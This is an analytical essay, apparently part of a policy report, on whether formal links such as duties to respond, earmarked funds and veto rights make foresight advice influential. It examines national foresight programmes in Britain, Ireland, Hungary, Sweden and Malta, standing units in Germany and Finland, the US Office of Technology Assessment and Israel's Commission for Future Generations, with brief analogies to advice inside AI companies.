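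If someone is hurt, a court may treat an ignored warning as evidence of negligence, but courts are only one source of pressure. Journalists can embarrass a company that ignored a warning, its researchers can resign, its customers may leave, and insurers can raise premiums or refuse cover. None of this requires a formal link. Willetts's department answered its advisers in public though no statute required it to, which suggests that custom and reputation can sometimes be enough to get advice answered.

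But the press and customers can't punish a company for ignoring a warning they never heard about, and many warnings inside AI companies are confidential. Employees may know about them, but some will have signed agreements not to talk. Courts mostly act after the harm, and insurers find it hard to price a kind of accident that has never happened. So the premise looks sound for confidential warnings about unprecedented harm but weak for public warnings about familiar harm. AI safety has both kinds, so ignoring a published forecast from a respected institute may carry a heavy enough penalty even without a formal rule.

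A formal link can make advice harder to ignore by attaching legal consequences. Where British law imposes a duty to consult, a public body that fails to consult properly risks judicial review, in which a court examines whether it acted lawfully. A link can also work through informal pressure. If a minister has to publish reasons for rejecting a recommendation, journalists and opposition politicians can examine those reasons and attack weak ones.

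Timing may matter as much as cost. The OECD also lists lateness as an obstacle to using foresight. The six-month rule for carbon budgets addresses that problem, and it would help even a minister eager for advice. A body without a formal link can also publish early, but it has to find out when the decision is due, and a company may not tell it.

Decision-makers can meet a formal duty without seriously considering the advice they receive. A minister can "take into account" a recommendation by reading it and dismissing it, and a company can answer every objection with the same paragraph. Even a well-designed law may leave room for delay. The Grantham Research Institute's *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (2018) recommended adding a legal deadline for the government to publish its plans for cutting emissions.

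A further limit is that the duty to give reasons applies to the level of the cap but not to the spending decisions that determine whether the country can stay under it. In June 2026 Parliament set the seventh carbon budget, a target of cutting emissions by about 87 per cent in 2038–42, in line with the Climate Change Committee's advice. The Committee's *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law* welcomed the vote and said that the priority was now delivery. CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reports that, around the same time, the prime minister announced a cut in the responsible department's capital spending to pay for defence.

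Defenders of links can fairly reply that a duty met only formally still leaves a record that a court or later inquiry can use, and that a link can only be expected to affect the decision it covers. But the carbon budget is poor evidence for either side, because nobody knows what level ministers would have chosen without the Committee. They may have wanted 87 per cent anyway, and a parliamentary committee had also endorsed the figure. The case does show that a link must be designed to cover the right decision. If an AI body had a right to comment on a company's safety policy, the company might adopt all of its advice and then give the safety team too little computing power.

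A formal link may give advice more influence but make it less valuable. Advisers with power over a decision may soften their findings to keep that power, and companies may hide information from people who can stop a release. Suppose a link triples the chance that advice changes a decision, from 10 to 30 per cent. If the link also halves the value of the advice, the expected benefit still rises by half, from 0.1 to 0.15 (0.3 × 0.5). If it cuts the value by three-quarters, the expected benefit falls to 0.075. The OECD thinks foresight groups need a reasonable degree of independence to challenge official assumptions, but that alone doesn't show which case is typical.

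### The selection problem

Foresight bodies with formal links may change more decisions than those without them simply because leaders who already wanted foresight created the links. The OECD suggests that governments establish foresight by mandate when leaders are strongly committed to it. A government that followed this advice would mostly create mandates where people were going to listen anyway.

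The distortion can be large. Suppose 100 ministries each face one decision on which a foresight body advises. In 50 of them the minister is keen on foresight, and the advice has a 60 per cent chance of changing the decision. In the other 50 the minister is reluctant, and the chance is 10 per cent. Assume that a formal link doesn't change these chances, but that 40 of the keen ministers create one and only 10 of the reluctant ones do.

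| | Linked ministries | Unlinked ministries |
|---|---|---|
| Keen ministers | 40, with 24 decisions changed | 10, with 6 decisions changed |
| Reluctant ministers | 10, with 1 decision changed | 40, with 4 decisions changed |
| Total | 25 of 50 changed (50 per cent) | 10 of 50 changed (20 per cent) |

In this example, linked bodies look two and a half times as effective even though the links have no effect. The difference disappears once we compare keen ministers only with other keen ministers, and reluctant ministers only with other reluctant ones, but in real life it is hard to tell which ministers are keen.

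Selection can also cause a simple comparison to understate the effect of formal links. A legislature may impose a duty on an agency precisely because the agency has a record of ignoring advice, in which case linked bodies would be advising less receptive agencies than unlinked ones.

The most useful cases are therefore those where the decision-maker didn't choose the link. Ministers in 2026 inherited their duties to the Climate Change Committee from a 2008 Act of Parliament, and a new chief executive may inherit a safety board from a predecessor. However, successors who hate an inherited rule may repeal it, so the remaining cases would over-represent those who tolerate it. Another approach is to follow one body before and after it gains a link, while the same people are in charge. This holds their attitude to foresight roughly constant, unless the link was added because that attitude had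 just changed.

### Evidence that would refute each claim

A single case in which a body without a formal link changed a decision would show that such links aren't necessary. To be convincing, the case would need a record of what the decision-maker originally intended, a different decision afterwards, and no other event that could explain the change. For example, a foundation's minutes might show that its board had agreed to spend nothing on AI and biological weapons. An institute with no tie to the foundation then publishes a forecast, and the next minutes show the board discussing it and voting to spend £3 million in this area.

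Anyone assessing a body has to decide from the written rules whether it has a formal link, before looking at what happened to its advice. Otherwise, someone who believes formal links are necessary might argue that the foundation must have had a link to the institute, perhaps through a trustee who always reads its work. If every channel through which advice reaches someone counts as a link, no evidence could refute the claim that links are necessary, and the claim would be no use in deciding what to build.

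A case can show that a formal link is not enough for influence only if the linked body disagreed with the original plan, because advice that endorses a plan gives nobody a reason to change it. For example, if a minister is advised to delay, publishes reasons for refusing, and goes ahead on the original date, the minister has fulfilled the duty to respond, which shows that such a duty does not guarantee influence. By contrast, when a body uses a working veto to block a release the company wanted, the decision changes by definition. The question is then whether the veto works, and the best evidence is a case in which the company badly wanted to go ahead and the people who could stop it refused to allow it.

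## National technology foresight and research budgets

In the 1990s European governments began bringing together scientists, industrialists and officials to work out which technologies would matter most in ten or twenty years, largely to decide which research to fund. These national foresight programmes are useful evidence on formal links because much of their advice concerned public spending, which is recorded in budgets. The programmes in Britain, Ireland, Hungary, Sweden and Malta are documented well enough to compare.

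None of the five programmes seems to have started with a rule requiring anyone to fund its recommendations. They differed in how much authority their sponsors had over the people who controlled the money, in when they reported, and in whether a minister or ministry was waiting for the results. The programmes are therefore better evidence on whether formal links are necessary than on whether such links are sufficient.

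### Britain's first programme

The Office of Science and Technology (OST), which ran British science policy, launched Technology Foresight in 1994. A 1993 white paper had said that public spending on science should create wealth and improve the quality of life, and the government wanted to know which research would do so. OST appointed a steering group under the Chief Scientific Adviser and 15 panels, each covering a sector such as chemicals, transport or financial services. The panels held workshops and ran a Delphi survey, in which people judge how likely developments are, see how others answered, and can then revise their answers.

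About 10,000 people took part in the UK's Technology Foresight Programme, according to the Royal Society's *Technology Foresight* (1995), and the Office of Science and Technology spent £1.6 million on it. The panels had less than a year, and the Royal Society thought the timetable had pushed them to draw conclusions before they had fully analysed their data. It called the Delphi survey "largely worthless". The panels made about 360 recommendations but refused to rank them, so the steering group drew up its own shorter, ranked list.

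These recommendations were not government policy, and departments could ignore them without breaking any rule. The prime minister did encourage people to act on them, and the steering group claimed that official endorsement gave every department "a clear remit" to take account of them. OST had much more power over the research councils, which award public grants for science, than over other departments. The councils reported to OST, while the other departments did not and had substantial research budgets of their own.

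In October 1995 the Royal Society's greatest concern was that the research councils would feel pressure to carry out as many recommendations as possible while other departments and industry did much less. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997) described something close to this. According to Times Higher Education's summary, the programme was influencing the research councils' priorities but had had limited impact on other departments. The committee of officials that coordinated the departments' response dealt almost entirely with their research priorities, although the panels had also identified many areas where regulation affected new technology.

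This is the closest national foresight comes to a controlled comparison. The same panels wrote all the advice at the same time, but the recipients differed in whether they answered to the office that had commissioned it. The selection problem is also smaller than usual, because enthusiasm for foresight was not the reason the councils reported to OST.

However, the two groups of recipients also had different purposes. Many of the recommendations were about funding research, which is the purpose of a research council but not of a transport ministry. The councils would probably have taken up more of the advice even if they had been independent of OST. Their link to OST was also its general authority over them, not a rule about foresight, so the comparison shows at most that recipients take up more advice when its sponsor has authority over them.

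It is also unclear how far the councils changed course. OST claimed great influence and pointed to the large share of council budgets that related to foresight priorities. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology replied that this spending would probably have happened anyway and that the real effect was "more at the margins". The 360 recommendations covered 15 sectors, so almost any research programme would have related to at least one of them.

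Hansard (1995) records that on 25 October an MP asked how ministers would stop foresight from taking money away from existing work. The science minister, Ian Taylor, answered that neither the research councils nor government departments had moved money from current work because of foresight, though new projects might take account of the findings as old ones ended. Taylor had a reason to be reassuring, and he was speaking only months after the panels had reported. But his statement is compatible with gradual change, since a council can alter its priorities without cancelling any grants. Together with the parliamentary review, it suggests that even the recipients under OST's control changed slowly and not by much.

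### Money reserved for foresight priorities

The government also set aside new money. Two days after his first answer, Taylor listed the sums (Hansard, 1995): £40 million over three years for a competition called the Foresight Challenge, £3 million for LINK (an existing scheme for joint research between universities and companies), and £70 million over four years for the rest of the trade department "to support innovation and foresight". Companies had to match the £40 million and part of the £70 million, which brought the package to about £170 million.

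The totals grew quickly in later statements. By July 1998, ministers were counting well over £350 million of public and private research "reflecting Foresight priorities", including 19 new LINK programmes worth some £160 million (Hansard, 1998). They now put the Foresight Challenge at £30 million of public money and over £60 million of private money. Such totals are weak evidence of influence, because a programme can reflect a Foresight priority even if Foresight did not lead to its creation. Taylor's list of LINK programmes that were taking foresight forward included one on industrial uses of enzymes, which its sponsors had announced in March 1995. The panels were publishing their reports that same year, so planning for the programme had probably begun before the panels finished.

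The Foresight Challenge is better evidence. Ministers created it after the panels had finished their work, so it was itself a result of their advice. It then became a formal link of the earmarked kind, because only projects on foresight priorities could win the money. The first round funded 24 of more than 500 bids. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology found that absence from the priority lists, as with nanotechnology, appeared to be "a fatal handicap" in competing for support. Some applicants must have won or lost because of what the panels had written. No one could show a comparable effect on the departments that were only encouraged to read it.

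The same finding also shows the risks of such a link. Even panel members admitted that the process for setting priorities was somewhat subjective and that the results depended on who sat on the panel and how much time it had. Because the fund was tied to the list, judgments made in 1994 would determine who got money for years, however fast the technology changed. The earmark also didn't necessarily increase total funding. Taylor called the Challenge extra money, but critics cited by the Parliamentary Office contrasted the limited follow-up funds with much larger cuts to the trade department's technology budget.

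After the 1997 election, the new government tried to involve other departments more in the foresight programme. Hansard (1997) records that Margaret Beckett, the minister in charge of trade and industry, ordered an audit of the programme within four weeks of taking office, then set up a group of ministers to oversee it and receive regular progress reports. In June 1998 her colleague John Battle said that departments' involvement had risen substantially in six months, "to its highest level ever" (Hansard, 1998).

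That before-and-after comparison of the same departments favours stronger oversight. But the government was assessing its own work, and the comparison covers departments' involvement rather than their spending. The election that led to the new group also brought in ministers who were keen on foresight, so either the group or the ministers could explain the change. The Scottish Higher Education Funding Council, which did not report to OST, also allocated £7.5 million over three years to foresight-related research.

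### Ireland

Ireland's programme was followed by far more money than Britain's, although its sponsor started with no special control over the budget. In March 1998 Noel Treacy, the minister for science, asked an advisory body, the Irish Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (ICSTI), to run a foresight exercise. The council set up eight panels for sectors ranging from pharmaceuticals to construction, had them look ahead to 2015, and reported in April 1999 (ICSTI 1999). According to Science Foundation Ireland, the exercise identified biotechnology and information technology as the engines of future growth and concluded that the country needed world-class research in selected parts of both. One of its main recommendations was that the government create a fund to pay for this research.

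The government did so within a year. In March 2000 the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment (2000) announced a Technology Foresight Fund of 560 million Irish pounds for 2000 to 2006, which it described as the largest single investment in research in the state's history. It set up Science Foundation Ireland to award the money, and the foundation became a statutory body in 2003. (The foundation gives its original budget as €646 million, though 560 million Irish pounds is about €711 million.) The fund averaged 80 million Irish pounds a year, while the Foresight Challenge averaged about £13 million a year in a country with about fifteen times as many people.

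A formal link can't explain the recommendations' influence. Treacy commissioned them but was free to ignore them, and his department carried out its own review and consultation before ministers sought the government's approval. The binding arrangements came afterwards, with the fund and the foundation.

The minister's own support for research spending explains more. Treacy wrote that he had asked for the exercise in the hope of "a sea-change in attitude at all levels" to investment in research. He evidently wanted higher spending before the panels met, so their advice can hardly have changed his mind. But it may have helped him persuade his colleagues, much as the British flood study gave officials something to show the Treasury. He also faced little obvious opposition from business. The chairman of Siemens in Ireland led the exercise, and managers from Intel and Ericsson praised the fund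 when the government announced it.

Timing helped too. The money came out of £1.95 billion set aside for research, technology and innovation in the National Development Plan, the government's investment programme for 2000 to 2006. The panels reported the year before the plan began, when the economy was growing fast and ministers had money to invest. Havas and colleagues treat Ireland as an exception to foresight's general tendency to shape decisions only after a delay.

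The plan also makes it harder to tell how much the exercise changed. The government might have spent £1.95 billion on research and innovation anyway, in which case the panels would have steered 29 per cent of it towards two fields and a new kind of funding body, still a large effect. But the evidence consists of ministers announcing their own fund and participants welcoming it, with no independent evaluation. Most likely, a minister who already wanted to spend more received a usable proposal just as a large budget was being divided up. We can't tell from the Irish case how he would have fared with the same proposal two years later.

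### Flooding and the British Treasury

In 2002 Britain relaunched Foresight as a series of separate projects, each on a single subject. Georghiou, Keenan and Miles (2010), in *Assessing the impact of the UK's evolving national foresight programme*, count this as the programme's third cycle, though Havas and colleagues call it the second round. The Chief Scientific Adviser backed the projects, which relied on government departments to take up the results. The projects had much the same formal position, so something else must account for most of the difference in their outcomes.

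The flooding project had the clearest connection to a budget. Defra, the environment ministry, sponsored it. Experts built four scenarios that varied in climate change and in social and economic conditions, then estimated the damage in each. The Government Office for Science's *Mid-term Review* (2011) reports that if policy stayed the same, annual losses by the 2080s would rise by anything from less than £1 billion to around £27 billion. It also puts the investment needed to keep the risk from rivers and the sea at about its present level at an average of £1 billion to £2 billion a year over fifty years. Most scenarios don't give a finance ministry numbers it could use, but these did.

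The project reported in April 2004, in time for that year's Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departmental budgets for the next few years. Members of the research team met Treasury officials two or three times. According to the evaluation that Havas and colleagues cite, the Treasury stressed the project's contribution to the review, which kept flood funding at the high level set in 2002. The project may therefore have first affected the budget by preventing a cut.

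In 2007, the Treasury announced that annual spending on flooding and coastal erosion would rise from £600 million in 2007–08 to £800 million in 2010–11. The Government Office for Science states that the Treasury "directly attributed" the increase to the project, but the passage it quotes supports a weaker link. In that passage, the Treasury mentions the project's warning that climate change would make floods worse and more frequent, then says that spending will rise "in line with this". The quotation starts partway through a sentence, and its wording ("both highlighted") implies that the Treasury also named another source. Two of the review's four authors had been lead experts on the project.

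The country had also just been through a summer of serious floods, which would have put pressure on any government to spend more. The increase was smaller than it sounded. In its *Fifth Report*, the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee complained that ministers kept repeating the £800 million figure, which applied only to the final year, and that the settlement was "far less impressive" when broken down.

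Even so, Dunleavy and colleagues found this to be the only one of eight projects with a discernible effect on a specific Treasury decision. No rule obliged the Treasury to respond. The researchers avoided making formal recommendations to Defra, and one person involved thought it was probably a good thing that the ministry believed it was coming up with the ideas itself. After the report came out, Foresight published an action plan that gave each follow-up task an owner and a completion date, including work to refine estimates of future funding needs. The plan may have kept the work going, but it did not bind the Treasury.

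Other projects had similar standing but much less effect. The project on the electromagnetic spectrum, which covers technologies that use light and radio waves, influenced the research councils' and trade department's calls for proposals. Fewer people applied than the funders had expected, and the field may not have been ready for commercial use. A project on online crime may have had less impact because the responsible minister moved on. An interviewee said of the addiction project that "there was a fanfare and then it went flat".

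The two projects that Dunleavy and colleagues rated highest, on flooding and obesity, each finished shortly before the government published a major strategy on the same subject. Severe floods in 2000 had already alarmed ministers, and Defra had begun consulting on a new approach by about 2002. A senior official said that the flooding project "came just at the right time" and helped to quantify the spending required. But a ministry already writing a strategy is likely to act without outside help, which makes it hard to show that well-timed advice was needed.

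### Hungary, Sweden and Malta

Hungary's foresight programme, which ran from 1997 to 2001, was the first full national exercise in a country moving from central planning to a market economy. A steering group and seven panels assessed the state of fields such as health, transport and information technology, described alternative futures, and proposed policies. An international team evaluated the programme in 2004, partly through a survey that drew 62 responses. Respondents thought it had encouraged longer-term thinking and more cooperation between disciplines, but rated its effect on the direction of industrial and public-sector research as weak.

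The government carried out few of the many recommendations. Passages from the reports appeared in documents on transport, health, the environment and information technology, but unevenly, either through personal contacts or because a finished text was available when an official needed one. Havas and colleagues add that the programme's broad visions of the country's future later shaped the National Development Plan for 2004 to 2006, and that the government's first science and innovation strategy, approved in March 2007, six years after the programme ended, refers to them explicitly. None of this evidence links a specific sum of money to the panels.

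Part of the problem was that the boldest proposals needed action from several ministries, so no single ministry could carry them out. A duty to respond would not have solved this by itself. If the transport ministry had been required to respond, for example, it could truthfully have said that the decision belonged partly to the health and finance ministries.

Sweden's second programme, which ran from 2002 to 2004, had the same timing problem. The government was preparing a research policy bill and a national innovation strategy over the same period, and the programme could have informed both. However, civil servants told the evaluators that the programme's synthesis report appeared too late to affect the bill. Readers also found the report party-political, which damaged its credibility, and it competed with many similar reports that officials had no time to read. The evaluators found little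 sign of direct influence on political decisions, although nearly everyone had enjoyed taking part. The most obvious result was a series of forums where young people debated the future.

A formal link with a deadline might have helped. If the organisers had been required to report six months before the bill, as Britain's Climate Change Committee must before a carbon budget, they would have had to finish the report in time or drop parts of it. But the link would not have made officials trust the report, which they found partisan.

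Malta ran its foresight exercise from 2002 to 2004, while it was preparing to join the European Union and rewriting many of its policies. The best-documented part was a pilot on information technology and education, which produced a vision of Malta in 2010. A later analysis concluded that the organisers had met the success criteria they had set in advance, including new partnerships between government and business. The main policy result was an updated research and innovation strategy, with a funding programme aimed at weaknesses the exercise had identified.

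That strategy covered 2003 to 2006, so it began before the exercise ended. The foresight work may have been well timed, feeding into the strategy while officials were still writing it, or officials may have been planning to update the strategy anyway. Malta also had fewer rival sources of advice than Sweden. Havas and colleagues argue that foresight can be more disruptive and visible in countries without an established system of evaluations and policy research, because it has less to compete with.

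### Timing and an interested customer

The evaluators that Havas and colleagues draw on kept returning to the same two conditions. Advice has to arrive while the decision is open, and somebody with authority has to want it and have the staff to absorb it. Havas and colleagues call an interested customer "a precondition" for any effect on policy. In the British round that began in 2002 the responsible minister was personally involved, and they think this probably led civil servants to spend more time on the results. (A minister's interest also threatens a programme's independence, as the Swedish case hints.)

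Formal links could supply some of this artificially, because a rule can set when advice arrives and require a reluctant ministry to read it. Havas and colleagues cite two cases, in the Netherlands and at the Austrian transport ministry, where governments built foresight into the making of a policy and it had a fairly immediate effect. But the selection problem applies to both, because these governments had already decided to use foresight.

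The table separates Britain's first programme into the audiences that received it, because their links differed.

| Programme | Link to the money | Timing | Audience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain 1994–95: research councils | Councils reported to the sponsor | Gradual, as old grants ended | Bodies whose job was to fund research | Priorities moved, mostly at the margins |
| Britain 1994–95: other departments | None | No particular decision in view | Ministries with many other duties | Limited response; more involvement claimed after 1997 |
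| Britain 1995: Foresight Challenge | Money earmarked after the panels' work | New fund, open to bids | Universities and companies | 24 of over 500 first-round bids funded; fields off the list struggled |
| Ireland 1998–99 | None until the fund was created | Just before a seven-year investment plan | A minister who wanted more research spending | Fund of 560 million Irish pounds |
| Britain 2002–04: flooding | Sponsored by Defra; no hold over the Treasury | Before a spending review and a flood strategy | A ministry already planning changes | Funding protected in 2004; some credit for the 2007 increase |
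| Hungary 1997–2001 | None apparent | Years before the plans that drew on it | Several ministries, none in charge | Slow, uneven use of text; few recommendations carried out |
| Sweden 2002–04 | None apparent | Too late for the Research Bill | Officials with too much to read | Little political influence |
| Malta 2002–04 | None apparent | During preparations to join the EU | A government revising its policies | Updated research strategy and funding programme |

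Ireland and the flooding project are evidence against the claim that foresight needs a formal link to influence a budget. Neither disproves it, because nobody recorded what the Irish government or the Treasury had intended to spend before reading the advice. But anyone defending the claim would have to argue that both governments would have made the same choices without foresight, including Ireland's selection of two fields and its creation of a new foundation.

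These cases don't show how much timing and willingness each mattered, because Ireland, Malta and the flooding project had both and Sweden had neither. The cases are also probably unrepresentative, since a government embarrassed by its programme would have had little reason to publish an evaluation.

The kind of advice these programmes gave also limits the comparison. Most of them recommended more or better-directed research, which scientists, technology companies and science ministers tend to like. The flooding project asked for expensive defences, but against a danger that voters had recently seen on the news. None of the programmes asked a powerful organisation to give up something it wanted because of a harm that had never happened. Advice without a formal link did badly in the one setting where part of the audience was indifferent, the British government departments of the mid-1990s.

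## Standing foresight units in governments and parliaments

National foresight programmes usually disbanded after they reported. A permanent unit ought to time its work better, because it can find out when a ministry will next write a strategy or budget and have something ready. Sweden's second programme reported too late for the research bill and had no later opportunity. A permanent unit can also train its staff, get to know the officials who might use its work, and remind them of it later. But it needs funding every year, often from the same government or parliament to which it gives unwelcome advice.

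It is hard to say whether permanent units change more decisions than temporary ones. A 2021 review by the School of International Futures for the Government Office for Science found a "limited evidence base" on the impact of foresight, and most existing case studies covered particular projects or units. The best remaining evidence comes from research on how units fit into their governments and from two parliamentary bodies that were abolished.

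### Inside the German ministries

Germany's ministries have foresight units but no binding rules on using them, which makes them a good test of whether being inside government is enough to influence decisions. Priebe, Veit and Warnke's *Understanding Foresight-Policy Interactions* (2025), which the OECD cited on this "loose coupling", draws on interviews with 31 civil servants in 2021 and 2022, including at least one from every ministry. At the time, 35 civil servants across the government worked mainly on foresight. The defence, foreign and research ministries had dedicated units, and the research ministry could spend €4.26 million on outside contractors in 2022.

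Priebe and colleagues use "institutionalisation" to mean the process by which working practices and routines take shape, of which setting up an office is only a part. They divide the process into four dimensions, adapting a framework from the sociologist Richard Scott.

| Dimension | What it covers | Position in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | Units, staff, budgets, coordination | Growing, but most units had low standing |
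| Regulative | Rules that require foresight, and penalties for skipping it | No formal rules or penalties |
| Normative | What officials expect of one another | No social obligation to use foresight; a few hundred people had taken the training course |
| Cognitive-cultural | Shared knowledge and habits of thought | Confusion about what foresight is; urgent business came first |

Foresight units within ministries are disconnected from the officials who draft policy and legislation, and so from decisions. The units mostly supported working-level staff and had few links to senior staff.

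The link between foresight and policy also breaks down between ministries. German ministers run their departments independently, and the chancellor can't tell them how to handle a particular matter. One ministry normally drafts a policy alone, and the others join later to check whether it interferes with their own plans. So no ministry is clearly responsible for a problem that crosses departments or is too new to belong to any of them. One interviewee likened foresight to a "king without a kingdom". The small foresight unit in the Chancellery, the chancellor's office, brought the ministries together to talk but had no mandate to coordinate them.

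Priebe and colleagues call these broken connections "loose ends" rather than the usual "mismatch" because they don't think foresight and policymaking are inherently incompatible. Politicians' focus on the day's business and its press coverage made matters worse, as did many officials' reported reluctance to publish scenarios in case people mistook an unlikely disaster for a prediction or even a plan. Keeping a scenario secret avoids that embarrassment, but it also prevents outsiders from asking what the ministry did about it.

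Many of the interviewees doubted that a duty to consult would remedy the lack of rules. They feared that a binding procedure would become a "paper tiger", and they were also sceptical about Finnish-style reports on the future. They had some reason to worry, because German ministries must already assess the consequences of every government bill, but typically use fixed indicators that leave little room for alternative futures. Research elsewhere has found that governments often adopt impact assessments to justify their policies without changing how they make policy.

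The same officials, however, thought that the best way to strengthen foresight was through the coalition agreement, in which the governing parties set out their joint programme. The 2013 agreement mentioned foresight, and several departments then founded units. The interviewees suggested that future agreements should also specify processes and goals. Such an agreement is also a written commitment, so they probably objected less to rules as such than to rules that nobody in power cared about. Priebe and colleagues similarly argue that money, training and networks will have little lasting effect unless governments also build suitable rules into planning and the drafting of laws, and that rules won't work alone.

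Priebe and colleagues explain well why foresight might go unused, but they did not try to measure its effect on decisions. Most of their interviewees had commissioned foresight or worked in a foresight group, and may find it easier to blame the organisation than the quality of the work. The Chancellery also funded the research. Since no ministry had a binding rule, the study could not compare ministries with and without one, so the "paper tiger" remains a prediction by experienced officials.

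### Isolated units elsewhere

Germany may be typical. In a July policy brief for the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs, Maharjan (2026) concludes that most foresight units worldwide remain isolated from core government decisions. He blames institutional design, including the mismatch between foresight's long view and governments' annual budgets and short electoral cycles. His remedies include a senior foresight official with a formal mandate who reports to the head of government or the cabinet. He also wants planners to budget for three to five investments from each scenario that would be worth making in other scenarios too.

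This is expert judgement. Maharjan gives no count of units to support "most". He says Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures shows the value of a place near the top, but he doesn't compare it with similar units lower down. His four headings (governance, capabilities, processes and practice) and several of his main examples also appear in George's *Embedding Strategic Foresight into Strategic Planning and Management* (2025), so the two should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

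George based his 27 recommendations on earlier research, his own experience and case studies of the foresight teams of Flanders, Singapore, the European Commission and the US Government Accountability Office. The publisher presents all four teams as successes. A study of successes cannot show whether failed units also had strong mandates and senior sponsors.

Finland's experience suggests that making foresight bodies permanent is not enough to give them influence over decisions. The country has had a parliamentary Committee for the Future and regular government reports on the future since the 1990s, along with several networks that connect foresight staff. Yet Solidarity Action Network's *Towards Long Term Governance*, which describes this system, cites a 2022 OECD finding that foresight's influence on Finnish decisions remained constrained.

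That year the OECD also recommended that Finland's state auditors look into the matter. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Monitoring of the operating environment and foresight activities to support strategic decision-making* (2022) reports that officials used foresight "to some extent" when preparing strategic decisions and sometimes overlooked it. Government bodies produced plenty of foresight material, but it was scattered and nobody coordinated it. Few agencies had a foresight function. The auditors couldn't work out what the state spent on foresight because agencies did not record the cost separately.

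They also describe how the problem reinforces itself. If decision-makers don't use foresight, they stop asking for it, so the people who produce it get less practice and their work gets worse. Decision-makers then have better reason to ignore it.

The auditors advised starting from decisions already in preparation. They said ministries should direct the people drafting a policy to relevant foresight, and run joint pilot projects to learn how. A foresight team that works this way knows the question and the deadline. However, officials may ask only about problems they have already noticed, and Maharjan warns that foresight becomes too narrow if it only answers requests. The National Audit Office of Finland describes regular foresight reports and work commissioned for particular policies as complementary.

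The Finnish report bases its description of the system on evidence the auditors gathered about how agencies worked. Its advice to tie foresight to pending decisions is their untested judgement about what would help. Such a tie would also be weaker than a duty to respond.

Governments can also give foresight work to a ministry that already controls money. Denmark's finance ministry coordinates strategic plans that look about ten years ahead. SGI's *Capacity for Strategic Foresight and Anticipatory Innovation*, part of a project that rates how well countries are governed, gives Denmark nine out of ten. But the score covers only the capacity to do foresight, and the plans deal largely with whether the public finances are sustainable, which a finance ministry would study anyway.

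### The US Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress for more than two decades but had no power over its votes. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, traces the office to Emilio Daddario, a congressman who wanted early warning in the 1960s of the harm that new technologies might do, especially to the environment. Opponents of regulation called the idea "technology arrestment". Supporters responded by emphasising a different purpose, giving Congress its own expert advice. One of them complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

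Members also guarded their own authority. When the House debated the bill in 1972, Delbert Latta, an Ohio Republican, objected that the committee's report described the new office's board as a "policymaking body". John Davis, who was steering the bill, agreed that the term was wrong. He assured Latta that the office would have no policymaking powers over Congress, so its sponsors had given up any claim to formal power before it opened.

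The Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, describes the terms of the Act. The office's board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The board chose the director and could dismiss him. The office could start a study if a committee chair or the board requested one, or if the director proposed it in consultation with the board. Government agencies had to supply information on request. Congress, however, did not have to use the finished study, which the Act treated as one factor to consider "whenever appropriate". The reports set out options without recommending any.

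The Act guaranteed that a study would reach the committee that had asked for it, but didn't tie the study to any particular vote, so the arrangement was closer to a standing commission than to a formal link. Kunkle argues that the tight control also led the office mainly to answer questions from Congress, rather than serve as the independent early-warning service Daddario had wanted.

The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports and other papers, and its annual budget grew from $2 million to $21.3 million. The Congressional Research Service credits its assessments with helping to shape public debate and laws on national security, energy, the environment and health care. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the office's introduction to its archive, also mentions "many items of legislation it influenced". Both claims are broad, with no specific law named and no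 account of what Congress would have passed otherwise. The office probably still had some influence, because many of the requests came from committees that had legislation to write, and Congress kept funding its work for over twenty years.

But many members of Congress thought the office had little effect. In 1979 Jim Sasser, the senator who chaired the subcommittee responsible for its budget, passed on complaints from colleagues that most of its studies were gathering dust in a warehouse. Both supporters and critics said it was too slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, and Congress sometimes made its decision before the report was ready, in which case having Congress as a customer didn't help.

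The office also made enemies in the 1980s, when it published a study sceptical of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some staff of political bias, and Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a former congressman, later said that the technology clearly wouldn't do what its backers promised and that the office had told the truth about it.

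Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 and proposed to close the office as part of a plan to shrink government. The House did not formally appoint its half of the board that year. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of the office's budget, admitted that the office had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies could do its work. Another Republican, Amo Houghton, proposed cutting its budget from $22 million to $15 million and moving the work to the Congressional Research Service. His proposal failed, partly because a Senate committee thought the merger would damage the Research Service. Congress gave the office $3.6 million to wind up its affairs.

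It is unclear how much politics mattered compared with cost. People had complained about duplication since the office opened, before the missile-defence study. But closing the office saved little money, and its reputation for bias among the party that had just won power probably hurt it.

Congress never repealed the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, so the Office of Technology Assessment could legally reopen whenever Congress funded it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to reopen it, but the final budget left the money out.

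### Israel's Commission for Future Generations

Israel gave its parliament, the Knesset, an adviser with much stronger rights. The Commission for Future Generations, which began work in 2001, could obtain information from public bodies and had to be given time to comment on bills. According to a paper from the Knesset (2016), it could also initiate bills. It was meant to bring "a dimension of the future" into legislation on subjects including the environment, natural resources and science. Its head, the judge Shlomo Shoham, had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee.

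The right to time to comment was a formal link because it guaranteed the Commission a chance to advise before a decision. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, a short profile, reports the World Future Council's view that the Commission also had an "informal veto power", which may have come from this right. Suppose a bill has to pass before the session ends in three weeks. If the Commission asks for a month to study it, the sponsors must negotiate or risk losing the bill, even though the Commission has no formal power to block it.

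None of this evidence identifies a bill that the Commission stopped or changed, so how much influence it had remains uncertain. The clearest sign that its rights mattered is how Knesset members reacted to them. *Institutions for a Sustainable Future* (2021) reports that the Commission lasted five years and that the Knesset did not renew it. A 2013 study by the Knesset's research centre, quoted by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD), attributed the closure to the cost and to members' feeling that the Commission had "too much authority to interfere in their work".

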